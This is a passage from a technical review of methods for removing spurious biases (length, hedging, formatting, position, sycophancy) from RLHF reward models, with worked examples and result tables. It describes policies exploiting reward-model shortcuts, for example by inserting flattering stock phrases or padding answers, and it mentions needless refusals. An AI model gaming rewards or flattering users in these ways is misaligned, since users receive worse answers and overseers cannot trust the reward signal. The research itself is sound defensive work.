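For a score difference m, the average loss over the two possible labels is

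−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The loss is 0.77 when the two versions' scores differ by m = 0.8, and it reaches its minimum of 0.69 when they are equal (m = 0). Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Tie Learning* that the gradient of this loss with respect to m is ½ tanh(m/2). In the example the gradient is 0.19, which pushes the length bonus down, and it falls to zero once both versions score the same. The pair doesn't affect how the model scores quality, because both versions have the same quality.

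Ties don't make either response the usual winner, so they add no average difference in length, and they can't leak weight from quality to length. They only make it costly for the score to depend on length. If the score differences are small and the irrelevant features vary equally in every direction, the weight on those features shrinks to at most this fraction of its former size:

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)s)

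Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, λ is the mean squared difference in each irrelevant feature among ordinary pairs, and s is the same quantity among ties. If 30% of the pairs are ordinary and λ = s, at most 30% of the weight remains.

Moya and colleagues tested that mixture on a small Llama model that chose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. In the training data, irrelevant details such as lobby size and renovation year correlated with quality.

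| Test data | Ordinary DPO | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlation as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Correlation suppressed | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Correlation reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

The ties corrected biases involving five irrelevant attributes at once without lowering accuracy on familiar data. A tie that varies bold text and lists together could also expose a bonus that depends on their combination, which separate Pearson penalties would miss. But the hotels are synthetic, and the experimenters knew exactly which details were irrelevant. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct ties at scale.

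The follow-up paper shows that a tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally, and that some ties can increase the model's reliance on irrelevant features. Choosing the ties with the largest score differences reduced this reliance by a similar amount with fewer ties.

Ties that annotators find in ordinary data are riskier. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that adding tied pairs to standard DPO reduced performance on translation and summarisation, and that a loss with an explicit "tie" outcome avoided this. If one translation in a tied pair is more accurate and the other more fluent, labelling the winner at random teaches the model to give less weight to both accuracy and fluency.

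### What else a rewrite changes

The quality of a counterfactual pair depends on the edit that produced it. Shortening an answer may remove a useful qualification, and the flip test would then count the loss of quality as length bias. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to check whether each rewrite had kept or changed the meaning as intended, but it rejected only about 1% or less. They acknowledge that the method assumes content and length can be cleanly separated.

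The rewriting model also adds its own style to the text. In the pairs with damaged content, which make up slightly more than half of the training data, GPT-4o-mini always wrote the losing response. A reward model could reduce its loss on these pairs by learning to recognise GPT-4o-mini's style. One remedy is to compare two rewritten versions, so that both have the same style.

Small editing errors harm some labels less than others. If an edit makes an already worse answer worse still, the label remains correct. But if an edit that was supposed to preserve quality damages it, labeling the pair a tie trains the reward model to ignore a real difference. Moya and colleagues argue that near-ties still work when the irrelevant attribute varies much more than quality does.

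### Letting a model propose the biases

Length was an obvious attribute to rewrite, but other attributes must first be identified. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose them. This explainer reads two responses that a reward model has scored and suggests specific features that might explain the difference in their scores. A second language model adds each feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score, and He and colleagues use these results to train the explainer further. After this training, 38–48% of its explanations passed, depending on the models involved.

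Six suspected biases were identified from 50 response pairs scored by one reward model: padding, polished language, repeating the user's details, mentioning adjacent topics, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. To create targeted preference pairs that would correct these biases, GPT-4o inserted one bias at a time into the rejected responses and left the chosen ones unchanged. The table compares the original reward models with versions trained further on either ordinary preference pairs or the same number of targeted pairs. The first two benchmarks test resistance to bias, and the third tests general judgement.

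| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Original | 70.2% | 62.6% | 58.6% |
| | Ordinary pairs | 74.8% | 65.1% | 59.4% |
| | Targeted pairs | 77.8% | 70.4% | 60.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Original | 70.2% | 69.0% | 63.5% |
| | Ordinary pairs | 76.2% | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| | Targeted pairs | 78.7% | 74.5% | 62.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 1.7B | Original | 76.9% | 75.8% | 70.7% |
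| | Ordinary pairs | 77.6% | 76.4% | 71.5% |
| | Targeted pairs | 78.0% | 76.6% | 70.3% |

Ordinary pairs alone gave 60–71% of the improvement on RewardHackBench, so comparing only with the original models would have greatly overstated the method's effect. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs accounted for most of the gain in the two older models but made little difference to the newer Skywork model.

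Training on ordinary pairs also lowered all three models' scores in RewardHackBench's sycophancy category by two to five points. Targeted pairs prevented this decline in FsfairX and RM-Mistral but not in Skywork. A reward model can therefore improve overall while becoming more vulnerable to one kind of bias.

A person or another model must still decide which features are unrelated to quality. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the rewrite adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a prediction about a model's accuracy. Nothing in the prompt supports that figure, so the edit changes the content as well as the style. Because the rewritten response is always the rejected one, the reward model could again learn to recognise the rewriter's text.

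### Reweighting the pairs already collected

Wang and colleagues change how much each existing pair counts instead of rewriting the pairs. They specify the bias using RM-Bench, a benchmark with concise, detailed and Markdown-formatted versions of correct and incorrect answers. The correct answer has the richer style on the Easy split, the styles match on Normal, and the incorrect answer has the richer style on Hard. A reward model that relies on style will do well on Easy and badly on Hard.

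The method, called patterning, has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary reward model.
2. Sample many slightly altered copies of it that still fit the training data well.
3. Estimate each pair's susceptibility, which predicts how giving the pair more weight would change the loss on each split. If the copies that do better on a pair also tend to do better on Hard, extra weight for that pair should help on Hard.
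4. Find the smallest set of weight changes predicted to lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss, then retrain with the new weights.

Wang and colleagues applied this to Gemma 2 9B and 74,508 preference pairs. One version used the losses on the three splits, and a finer version divided each split into five domains, giving 15 losses.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
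|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Weights from 3 losses | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Weights from 15 losses | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

The three-loss version gained 14.2 points on RM-Bench Hard and lost 14.0 on Easy. Its accuracy fell slightly on Normal, where style can't help, so the reward model became less dependent on style but no better at judging content. The 15-loss version improved overall accuracy on RM-Bench but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

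Reducing the weight of biased pairs can lower accuracy, as results in one domain show. On Easy prompts that mention sensitive topics but deserve an answer, the three-loss version's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. These pairs favour length, but they also train the reward model not to prefer needless refusals. The method had reduced their average weight to 0.27 and given 27% of them negative weights. It handles negative weights by swapping the labels, so training rewarded the refusals in those pairs. Restoring all 2,112 weights to 1 reduced the loss in accuracy from 44.1 points to 13.3 and kept the gain on Hard.

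Weights based on length alone did far worse than the three-loss weights. They overcorrected, leaving Hard accuracy above Easy accuracy, and lowered RewardBench 2 scores much more. The three-loss weights still corrected mainly for length. Among pairs of similar length, they had almost no correlation with lists, headers or other formatting, even though RM-Bench varies both length and format.

Patterning works without a description of the bias in words, but it needs a benchmark that reveals the bias. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result, and they also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours. Reusing the three-loss weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points on Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B.

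## Removing a direction from the reward model's internal activations

Changing the preference data means training a new reward model. The methods in this section instead correct a trained model while it scores a response, by editing its activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text). The last layer of a model with eight billion parameters typically produces about 4,000 numbers for each token, and the reward head computes the score from the final token's numbers.

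### Two meanings of "linear"

Li and colleagues call a method linear if it treats a bias as a straight-line relationship between the score and an attribute. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks also say that a network stores an attribute linearly if the attribute corresponds to one direction in the space of activations, so that a fixed weighted sum of the activations, called a linear probe, can read it.

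Neither kind of linearity implies the other. Activations are a non-linear function of the text, so the position along a single direction can rise with length, level off or peak at 300 tokens, and removing that direction removes the bias in every case. A score could also rise linearly with length while the network encodes length along several directions, and removing only one of them would leave part of the bias.

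Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, applied a linear probe to reward models before the recent work on length. They trained it on about 400 answers labelled as sycophantic or not, then subtracted its reading:

corrected score = score − λ × probe reading

They chose λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward among answers to the same prompt. To test the correction, they sampled up to 32 comments on a poem and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, the comment chosen with the original reward model depended more on whether the user had claimed to like the poem, while the one chosen with the corrected score depended less on it. They did not measure whether the comments stayed as good in other respects.

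### How the projection works

Fein and colleagues remove the direction itself, which avoids having to choose λ:

1. Collect contrasting examples. For length, these are a verbose and a concise correct answer to each question.
2. Run the reward model on all of them and record the final-layer activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activation of the concise answers from that of the verbose ones, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives the probe direction p.
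4. For a new response with activations h, compute the reading p · h and subtract that much of p: h_new = h − (p · h)p. The result is perpendicular to p, so this step is a projection onto p's orthogonal complement, or null space.
5. Pass h_new to the reward head to get the corrected score.

To remove several biases, they first make the probe directions perpendicular to one another.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two verbose answers have activations (4, 6) and (6, 4), and two concise ones have (1, 2) and (3, 0). The averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1), and their difference is (3, 4). Dividing the difference by its length, 5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8). The reward head has weights w = (2, 1).

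| New response | Activation | Score | Reading p · h | Activation after projection | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short correct answer | (3, 0) | 6 | 1.8 | (1.92, −1.44) | 2.4 |
| The same answer, padded | (4.2, 1.6) | 10 | 3.8 | (1.92, −1.44) | 2.4 |
| Long incorrect answer | (3, 4) | 10 | 5 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Padding used to add four points and now adds nothing, and the short correct answer beats the long incorrect one. With a linear reward head, the whole procedure amounts to

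corrected score = score − (w · p)(p · h)

Here w · p is 2. Removing the direction is the same as applying Papadatos and Freedman's penalty with λ set by the reward head's weights. If a reward model gives long answers lower scores, w · p is negative, and removing the direction raises those scores.

The projection also works when the score rises and then falls with length. Suppose lengthening the short answer from 100 to 300 tokens moves its activation two units along p, and lengthening it to 500 tokens moves it back. The scores are 6, 10 and 6, and their Pearson coefficient with length is zero, but the corrected score is 2.4 at every length. However, the contrasting examples used to build the probe must differ along p on average. Comparing 100-token answers with 500-token ones would give an average difference of zero, and so no probe.

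The projection can also remove useful information. For example, the first number in the activation might track correctness. Raising it by one added two points to the score before the projection but adds only 0.8 afterward, because p is not perpendicular to that number's axis.

*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at detecting an attribute if and only if the groups with and without it have the same average activation. Projecting out the difference between the two averages makes them equal on the examples used to compute it. A linear reward head then gives both groups the same average score on those examples, which is all that a zero Pearson coefficient guarantees for a yes/no attribute.

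The choice of contrast matters when the attribute is related to quality. He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with image data in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They prove that if an attribute is associated with the label a model should predict, any edit that removes the attribute's linear trace both overall and among examples with the same label also destroys the linear signal for the label. Fein and colleagues use only correct answers in the length contrast because they aim to remove length among answers of equal quality, which leaves the signal for quality usable.

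### Overcorrection in newer reward models

Fein and colleagues tested the same five reward models as in the re-test of local regression. For each GSM8K problem, they took a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words), both written by a Llama model. They then had the Llama model lengthen the correct solution, to an average of 477 words. A reward model that ignores verbosity should prefer the correct solution equally often whether it is the original or the longer version. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct solution, before and after the projection.

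| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |

The older model scored at about chance on the concise solutions, so its 83.7% on the verbose ones came from their length. The four newer models have the opposite bias. They lose between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct solution is verbose, so the curation of their training data apparently overcorrected for length. The paper does not mention checking the rewritten solutions for new mistakes, which may explain some of the lower scores.

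The projection reduced the bias in both directions. It raised the newer models' accuracy on verbose solutions by about 10 points on average and changed their accuracy on concise ones by less than a point.

The same length probes worked less well on RewardBench 2, which covers safety, reasoning and chat. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067 for the older model, but rose from 0.369 to 0.441 for the Allen Institute model and slightly for the other three. Fein and colleagues interpret these increases as the probe undoing an overcorrection. But the correlations were already positive, so on this measure the projection moved them further from zero.

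One possible explanation is that the correlation pools responses to different prompts. Another is that the Allen Institute model penalises padding in mathematics but favours length elsewhere. A single direction cannot correct both tendencies, because w · p has the same sign for every response. The projection also lowered that model's benchmark accuracy from 79.8% to 77.9%, although average accuracy across the five models fell by only 0.8 points.

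For best-of-64 selection on AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues built new probes by contrasting the two longest and two shortest answers to each prompt. Removing the directions these probes found reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04, while local regression raised it to 0.12. On GSM8K, removal reduced it from 0.08 to 0.01, while local regression raised it to 0.10.

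The projection may have done better only because the probe compares answers to the same prompt, which cancels out differences between prompts. Subtracting a length term fitted within prompts might work just as well, but the paper does not test this.

Length-controlled win rates against the uncorrected choices were between 51.5% and 54.4% for four of the models. The Allen Institute model's rate was 46.2%, lower than with local regression. The longest answers to a prompt may be more informative than the shortest, so the probe may have removed some useful signal. On GSM8K, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, almost entirely because of the older model. Accuracy for the other four changed by at most 0.2 points.

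### Hedging, stated confidence and position

The probe for hedging contrasts identical answers with and without the hedging phrase. Before the projection, the five models lost an average of 22.6 points of accuracy on hedged correct answers. The projection brought this loss close to zero in all five.

The projection removed most of the models' general bias against hedging, and their remaining preference depended partly on whether they could rank the unhedged answers correctly. When a model could, it still scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version in 56–77% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. When it could not, it usually scored the hedged version higher.

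In a related test, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured whether the label the reward model preferred matched its accuracy. Removing the confidence directions completely raised the rank correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork Qwen 8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama 8B and from 0.27 to 0.10 for the Allen Institute model. Removing only half of the component left the correlation at 0.35 for the Skywork Llama model and raised it to 0.33 for the Allen Institute model. The directions evidently contained both bias and real information, in proportions that varied between models.

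Position bias means favouring an answer because of its place in a list of options. It was strongest in the older model, whose accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics had a standard deviation of 27.7 points across the four positions. The projection reduced this to 4.3 points. In the newer models, the projection often had little effect. The standard deviation fell only from 17.2 to 16.0 for Skywork Qwen 0.6B and did not fall for Skywork Llama 8B.

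### Why the sycophancy probe failed

To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's question. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favoured it in 24–63% of cases, even on questions they could otherwise answer correctly.

The probe distinguished agreeing with the user's suggestion from giving another answer. Averaged over the five models and four datasets, removing the probe's direction reduced agreement with wrong suggestions from 44% to 38%. But the removal mostly made the reward models worse at using help. On questions that they had got wrong by themselves, agreement with correct suggestions fell from 51% to 27%.

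This could have happened because the examples did not distinguish between justified and unjustified agreement. Papadatos and Freedman had warned in 2024 that a probe trained only on matters of opinion learns to penalise all agreement, including agreement that the Earth is round, so they added questions with known answers and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) found the same side effect in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that generates text. On some topics, the model agreed with whichever of two opposite opinions the user expressed. Steering it along the average difference between its activations when agreeing and when disagreeing cut this agreement by 89%, but also cut agreement with true statements by 14%. The model's activations for the two kinds of agreement lay in largely separate regions, but the steering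 direction overlapped equally with both.

### Does the sorting test show that some biases are non-linear?

Fein and colleagues call length, hedging and position "low-complexity" biases, and sycophancy and sensitivity to writing style "high-complexity" biases. Style sensitivity here means that a reward model's scores correlate with how typical a response is of a particular language model. These correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.37 in one case. The categories describe whether removing a direction works, and the researchers say the categories do not establish whether a bias is strictly linear inside the network.

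It also offers a separate test as evidence that the categories reflect how reward models store the biases. The test trains a linear classifier to distinguish two groups of examples by their final-layer activations, removes the direction the classifier used, and trains a new classifier. Each classifier is scored by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example from one group above a random example from the other. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If one direction holds all the linear information, the AUC should start high and drop to about 0.5 after that direction is removed.

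| Bias | AUC of first classifier (range over five models) | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Writing style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

The results for writing style closely resemble those for position, but the two are in different categories. The paper does not report trying to remove a style direction from the reward models, so it does not show that such a correction would fail. A good result on the test does not guarantee success either. For position in Skywork Qwen 0.6B, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.51, but the bias on multiple-choice mathematics barely changed.

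For sycophancy, the test uses a different contrast from the probe. It measures how well a classifier can distinguish agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one. The low AUCs mean that a linear classifier can barely tell them apart in the final layer, which helps explain why the projection damaged both. But the test did not include a non-linear classifier. If that failed too, the more likely explanation would be that the final layer contains little information, in any form, about whether the user is right.

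Earlier layers may contain the information needed to separate the two kinds of agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) looked for directions that separate them in language models, using simple arithmetic and facts that the models knew. In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the directions for the two kinds were almost identical. In layers 20 to 30, a linear probe separated them with an AUC above 0.97, and after layer 30 the directions became somewhat more similar again. Steering along one direction changed that kind of agreement while barely affecting the other.

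These findings come from text generators, and a reward model built from one may store agreement differently. Still, they suggest the sycophancy probe may have failed because it used the wrong contrast in the wrong layer. Papadatos and Freedman's probe, which did reduce sycophancy, read layer 16 and averaged over all the tokens of an open-ended answer. But its training data included feedback on other poems, which made the test easier.

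### Editing single neurons

Two other methods from 2026 intervene earlier in the network. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) proposes CIRM, which edits individual neurons, the units that each produce one activation. CIRM targets length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each attribute, it finds the neurons whose activations have the strongest positive and negative rank correlations with that attribute across 500 examples. It then fixes those neurons at their median values, so that they no longer vary with the text. CIRM edited 1.7% of the neurons in the reward model GRM and less than 0.1% in another, FsfairX. Most of the edited neurons were in early layers.

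Holding a neuron's activation constant removes its influence, however that activation varies with length. But selecting neurons by rank correlation can miss one that is most active at middle lengths.

Shinoda and colleagues argue that existing length corrections raise accuracy on unbiased examples, where the better response is shorter, but lower it on biased ones, where the better response is longer. The table gives their results for FsfairX. The first two columns are from RewardBench and the rest are from RM-Bench. In RM-Bench, the correct answer has the richer style on Easy and the plainer style on Hard.

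| Correction | Better response longer | Better response shorter | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| Fixed length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| Local regression | 93.5% | 86.0% | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| CIRM | 95.3% | 78.0% | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |

Giving up any shortcut involves some trade-off, but the fixed penalty looks like a real improvement because it gained more than it lost on RewardBench and raised accuracy on RM-Bench Normal, where style cannot help. Local regression overcorrected on RM-Bench, leaving the model much more accurate on Hard than on Easy.

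CIRM avoided the trade-off on FsfairX mainly because it changed the model very little. When choosing between responses for a new preference dataset, the model picked the one with more characters 63% of the time both before and after correction. CIRM had a somewhat larger effect on GRM, where this share fell from 55% to 52% and accuracy on Hard rose by 1.9 points. For both models, accuracy fell by about one point on pairs where the better response had fewer paragraphs. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the edits for different biases may interfere with one another.

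They also trained two language models with DPO on preferences from each reward model. CIRM raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval in all four combinations, by 0.4 to 4.4 points, and the raw win rate in three. The fixed penalty raised the length-controlled rate more, by 2.8 to 7.0 points, but lowered the raw rate by 2.9 to 7.3 points. They attribute such losses to excessive penalties on long answers, but the losses could also come from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

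### Editing sparse-autoencoder features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, which are often easier to interpret than neurons. Only a few features are active at once. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used existing autoencoders to remove format bias. They compared 500 Markdown answers with plain-text copies and selected the 10 features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, including one that responds to the asterisks that mark bold text. During scoring, SteerRM sets these 10 features to zero and converts the result back into activations.

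Across six reward models built on Llama 3.1, accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 7.3 points on Hard and fell by 5.1 on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. The models relied less on format but did not become better at judging content. In a small test of another bias, adding polite phrases to incorrect answers lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and removing politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

The choice of features depends on the reward model. When Sun and colleagues applied features selected on a Skywork model to the Tulu reward model, Tulu's accuracy on Normal fell from 73.8% to 63.4%, compared with 73.6% when the features were selected on Tulu itself. The Tulu model apparently used some of the Skywork features to judge content.

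Sun and colleagues conclude that a sparse autoencoder is necessary, because a simpler edit to the activations reduced average accuracy to between 48% and 60%. That edit subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain text from every response's activations. If plain answers sit at 0 along the format direction and Markdown answers at 4, subtracting 4 from both moves them to −4 and 0. The gap remains, and the plain answers end up outside the normal range. A projection, the method Fein and colleagues used, would put both at 0. Sun and colleagues did not test projection, so the failure of subtraction is weak evidence against it.

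## Matching distributions and limiting information

Removing a direction from a trained model works only if someone has found the right direction. The methods below again change how the reward model is trained, and none of them assumes that a bias is linear. One makes the distribution of scores the same at every length, and the others limit the information that can reach the score. Li and colleagues propose one of these others as an alternative to single-bias and linear corrections.

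### Comparing whole distributions

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, call a score counterfactually invariant to length if it would have been the same had the response been longer or shorter. They consider such alternative versions too hard to write, so they rely on a condition that can be tested on ordinary data, which is that the score is statistically independent of length. In their causal diagram, every counterfactually invariant score meets this condition.

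To push the score towards independence, they penalise the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions P and Q. Its square is

MMD²(P, Q) = the largest value of (average of f under P − average of f under Q)²

where f ranges over a class of smooth functions. If the only function allowed were the score itself, MMD would compare the two averages and nothing else. The wider class also detects differences in spread and shape. In practice, nobody has to search for the best f, because a kernel k, a formula for how similar two scores are, gives the answer directly:

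MMD²(P, Q) = average k(p, p′) + average k(q, q′) − 2 × average k(p, q)

Here p and p′ are independent draws from P, and q and q′ are independent draws from Q. In an earlier example, plain answers scored 4, 5 or 6 and flattering ones scored 1, 5 or 9, so flattery had no correlation with the score. The kernel k(a, b) = e^(−(a − b)²/2) averages 0.633 over pairs of plain scores, 0.333 over pairs of flattering scores and 0.248 over pairs with one of each, which makes MMD² about 0.47. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

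Length takes too many values to treat each as a group, so Wang and colleagues sort responses into 10, 20 or 30 length bins and add up the MMD between every two bins. This would detect a score that peaks at 300 tokens. But 30 bins require 435 comparisons, and a batch of 128 preference pairs has fewer than nine responses per bin on average. Each bin also mixes responses to different prompts, so the method has the same weakness as pooled correlations.

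Bins can also represent combinations of attributes. Four bins, one for each combination of bold text and lists, would be enough to detect the bonus for having one but not both, which checking each feature separately misses. To reduce discrimination, Wang and colleagues defined 60 bins, one for each combination of four age groups, three gender groups and five racial groups. In a test of yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, the average effect of demographic attributes fell from 0.121 with the ordinary reward model to 0.058 with their method. General quality changed little in GPT-4's comparisons. However, each added attribute multiplies the number of bins.

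### Whether MMD flattens real differences

The method's penalty compares responses of different lengths. A second version, which Wang and colleagues call conditional, compares chosen responses only with other chosen responses, and rejected ones only with other rejected ones. Li and colleagues object that the method forces chosen and rejected responses towards the same distribution of scores, which could erase the difference between good and bad answers. This misdescribes the penalty, because neither version directly pulls chosen and rejected responses together.

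A narrower form of the objection does hold, because the penalty also reduces justified differences in score when longer answers really are better. The causal diagram excludes this case by assumption. Independence also does not guarantee invariance, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because two causal effects can cancel each other out.

One of their experiments shows both outcomes. They trained policies to classify reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review mentioned a certain concept, such as food. The table averages results over three concepts for each dataset. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept, and bias is how far a mention shifts the prediction in either direction.

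| Reward model | Yelp accuracy | Yelp bias | IMDB accuracy | IMDB bias | Amazon accuracy | Amazon bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 13.9 | 73.9% | 18.2 | 67.0% | 9.9 |
| MMD, all responses | 97.7% | 3.8 | 88.0% | 11.7 | 65.3% | 2.3 |
| MMD, conditional | 98.6% | 0.6 | 57.6% | 6.2 | 82.4% | 1.8 |

The conditional version reduced the bias most on all three datasets. It also raised accuracy on Yelp and Amazon, but lowered it by 16 points on IMDB. The IMDB result is consistent with the criticism about flattening, although a poorly chosen penalty weight could also explain it. The accuracy gains on the other two datasets show that such a loss is avoidable.

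Wang and colleagues also added the flattering phrase "Yes, you are right." to the training data. It opened the chosen response in 80% of pairs and the rejected one in the other 20%. After PPO with the ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 sampled answers on 92.7% of test prompts. The penalty over all responses reduced this to 62.6%, and the conditional version reduced it to 19.8%. The user's suggested answer in these prompts was correct, so the test measures how often the model uses a stock phrase, not whether it agrees with mistakes.

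### Compressing the representation

MMD still requires the developer to name the attribute. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, try to avoid this with an information bottleneck, which makes the reward model work from a compressed summary of each response. Their objective is to maximise

I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

where X is the input, S is the summary and Y is the annotators' choice. The first term is what the summary reveals about the choice, and the second is whatever else it reveals about the input. Neither can be computed exactly, so training uses bounds:

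1. For each response, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every number in the summary.
2. It draws each number from the corresponding bell curve, and a small network turns the resulting summary into a score.
3. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss stands in for the first term.
4. The KL divergence between each bell curve and a standard one stands in for the second. For one number, it is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

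A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every response carries no information and adds no penalty. If μ is 1 for some responses and −1 for others, with σ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.82β per response. Training will keep that number only if it improves the prediction of annotators' choices enough to outweigh the penalty. A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), uses the same objective.

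The penalty depends on how much information the summary carries, not on what the information is about. Length takes little information to represent, and it often predicts the label. In the OpenAssistant data, a bonus for the longer response alone reduced the loss. Unless β is large enough to outweigh such a gain, keeping length in the summary improves the objective. Miao and colleagues argue that annotators value detail and not length itself, so the bottleneck should keep detail and discard length. But if detailed answers are nearly always long, the labels barely distinguish detail from length, and length is simpler to encode.

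The method is better suited to random labelling errors, because no feature of a response predicts them. In simulations, Miao and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of annotators and reversed 25% of its labels. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's measured reward kept rising while its true quality eventually fell, whereas with InfoRM both kept rising. In a test on real preference data, GPT-4 compared answers to helpfulness prompts from the InfoRM policy and from a policy trained on an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. It preferred the InfoRM policy's answers in 49.0% of comparisons and the other policy's in 19.5%.

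The summaries also provide a warning signal for biases that nobody has named. Miao and colleagues group the policy's responses into clusters, measure the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response by the starting model, and add up these distances, weighted by cluster size. In one run with an ordinary reward model, this total jumped between training steps 600 and 700, when unusual responses began to appear. Across 16 datasets, most of the responses that GPT-4 judged over-cautious, off-topic or repetitive lay far from those of the starting model.

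### Splitting the representation in two

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, extend InfoRM by giving unwanted information somewhere to go. Their method, CausalRM, has five parts:

1. An encoder turns the final activations into two summaries, a "causal" one of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" one of 512.
2. The reward head reads only the causal summary and trains on the usual preference loss.
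3. A decoder reconstructs the original activations from both summaries together, which discourages the encoder from discarding information.
4. An adversary, a small network, learns to predict the annotators' choice from the non-causal summary. The training signal changes sign before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to make this prediction fail.
5. KL penalties like InfoRM's limit the information in each summary.

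Despite its name, the causal summary can end up containing a bias such as response length. If longer responses win more often, length helps the adversary, so training encourages the encoder to remove it from the non-causal summary. The decoder still needs length to reconstruct the activations, which favours moving it into the causal summary, where the reward head can use it. Only the KL penalty on the causal summary counteracts this.

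Yang and colleagues prove that a representation can recover the true causal factors, but the proof requires data from environments that differ only in the irrelevant factors. It also assumes that those factors do not affect the reward signal, which excludes annotators who are biased towards length. Their training loss contains no term that compares environments.

The results are nevertheless strong. Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with *ODIN*'s linear penalty and with MMD, both of which required them to specify the attribute to correct. The maths columns in the table report accuracy on preference pairs. For the phrase columns, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected dialogue responses during training, then to a random 30% of test responses.

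| Reward model | Maths, familiar sources | Maths, new sources | Phrase test, familiar sources | Phrase test, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| *ODIN* | 68.8% | 83.2% | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| MMD | 69.3% | 83.6% | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 66.8% | 57.3% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% |

The linear penalty and MMD scored within half a point of each other in every column, so replacing the linear penalty made little difference to accuracy here. It made somewhat more difference to length sensitivity in mathematics. Yang and colleagues grouped solutions by length and measured the standard deviation of the groups' average scores, which was 0.12 for *ODIN*, 0.09 for MMD and 0.03 for CausalRM.

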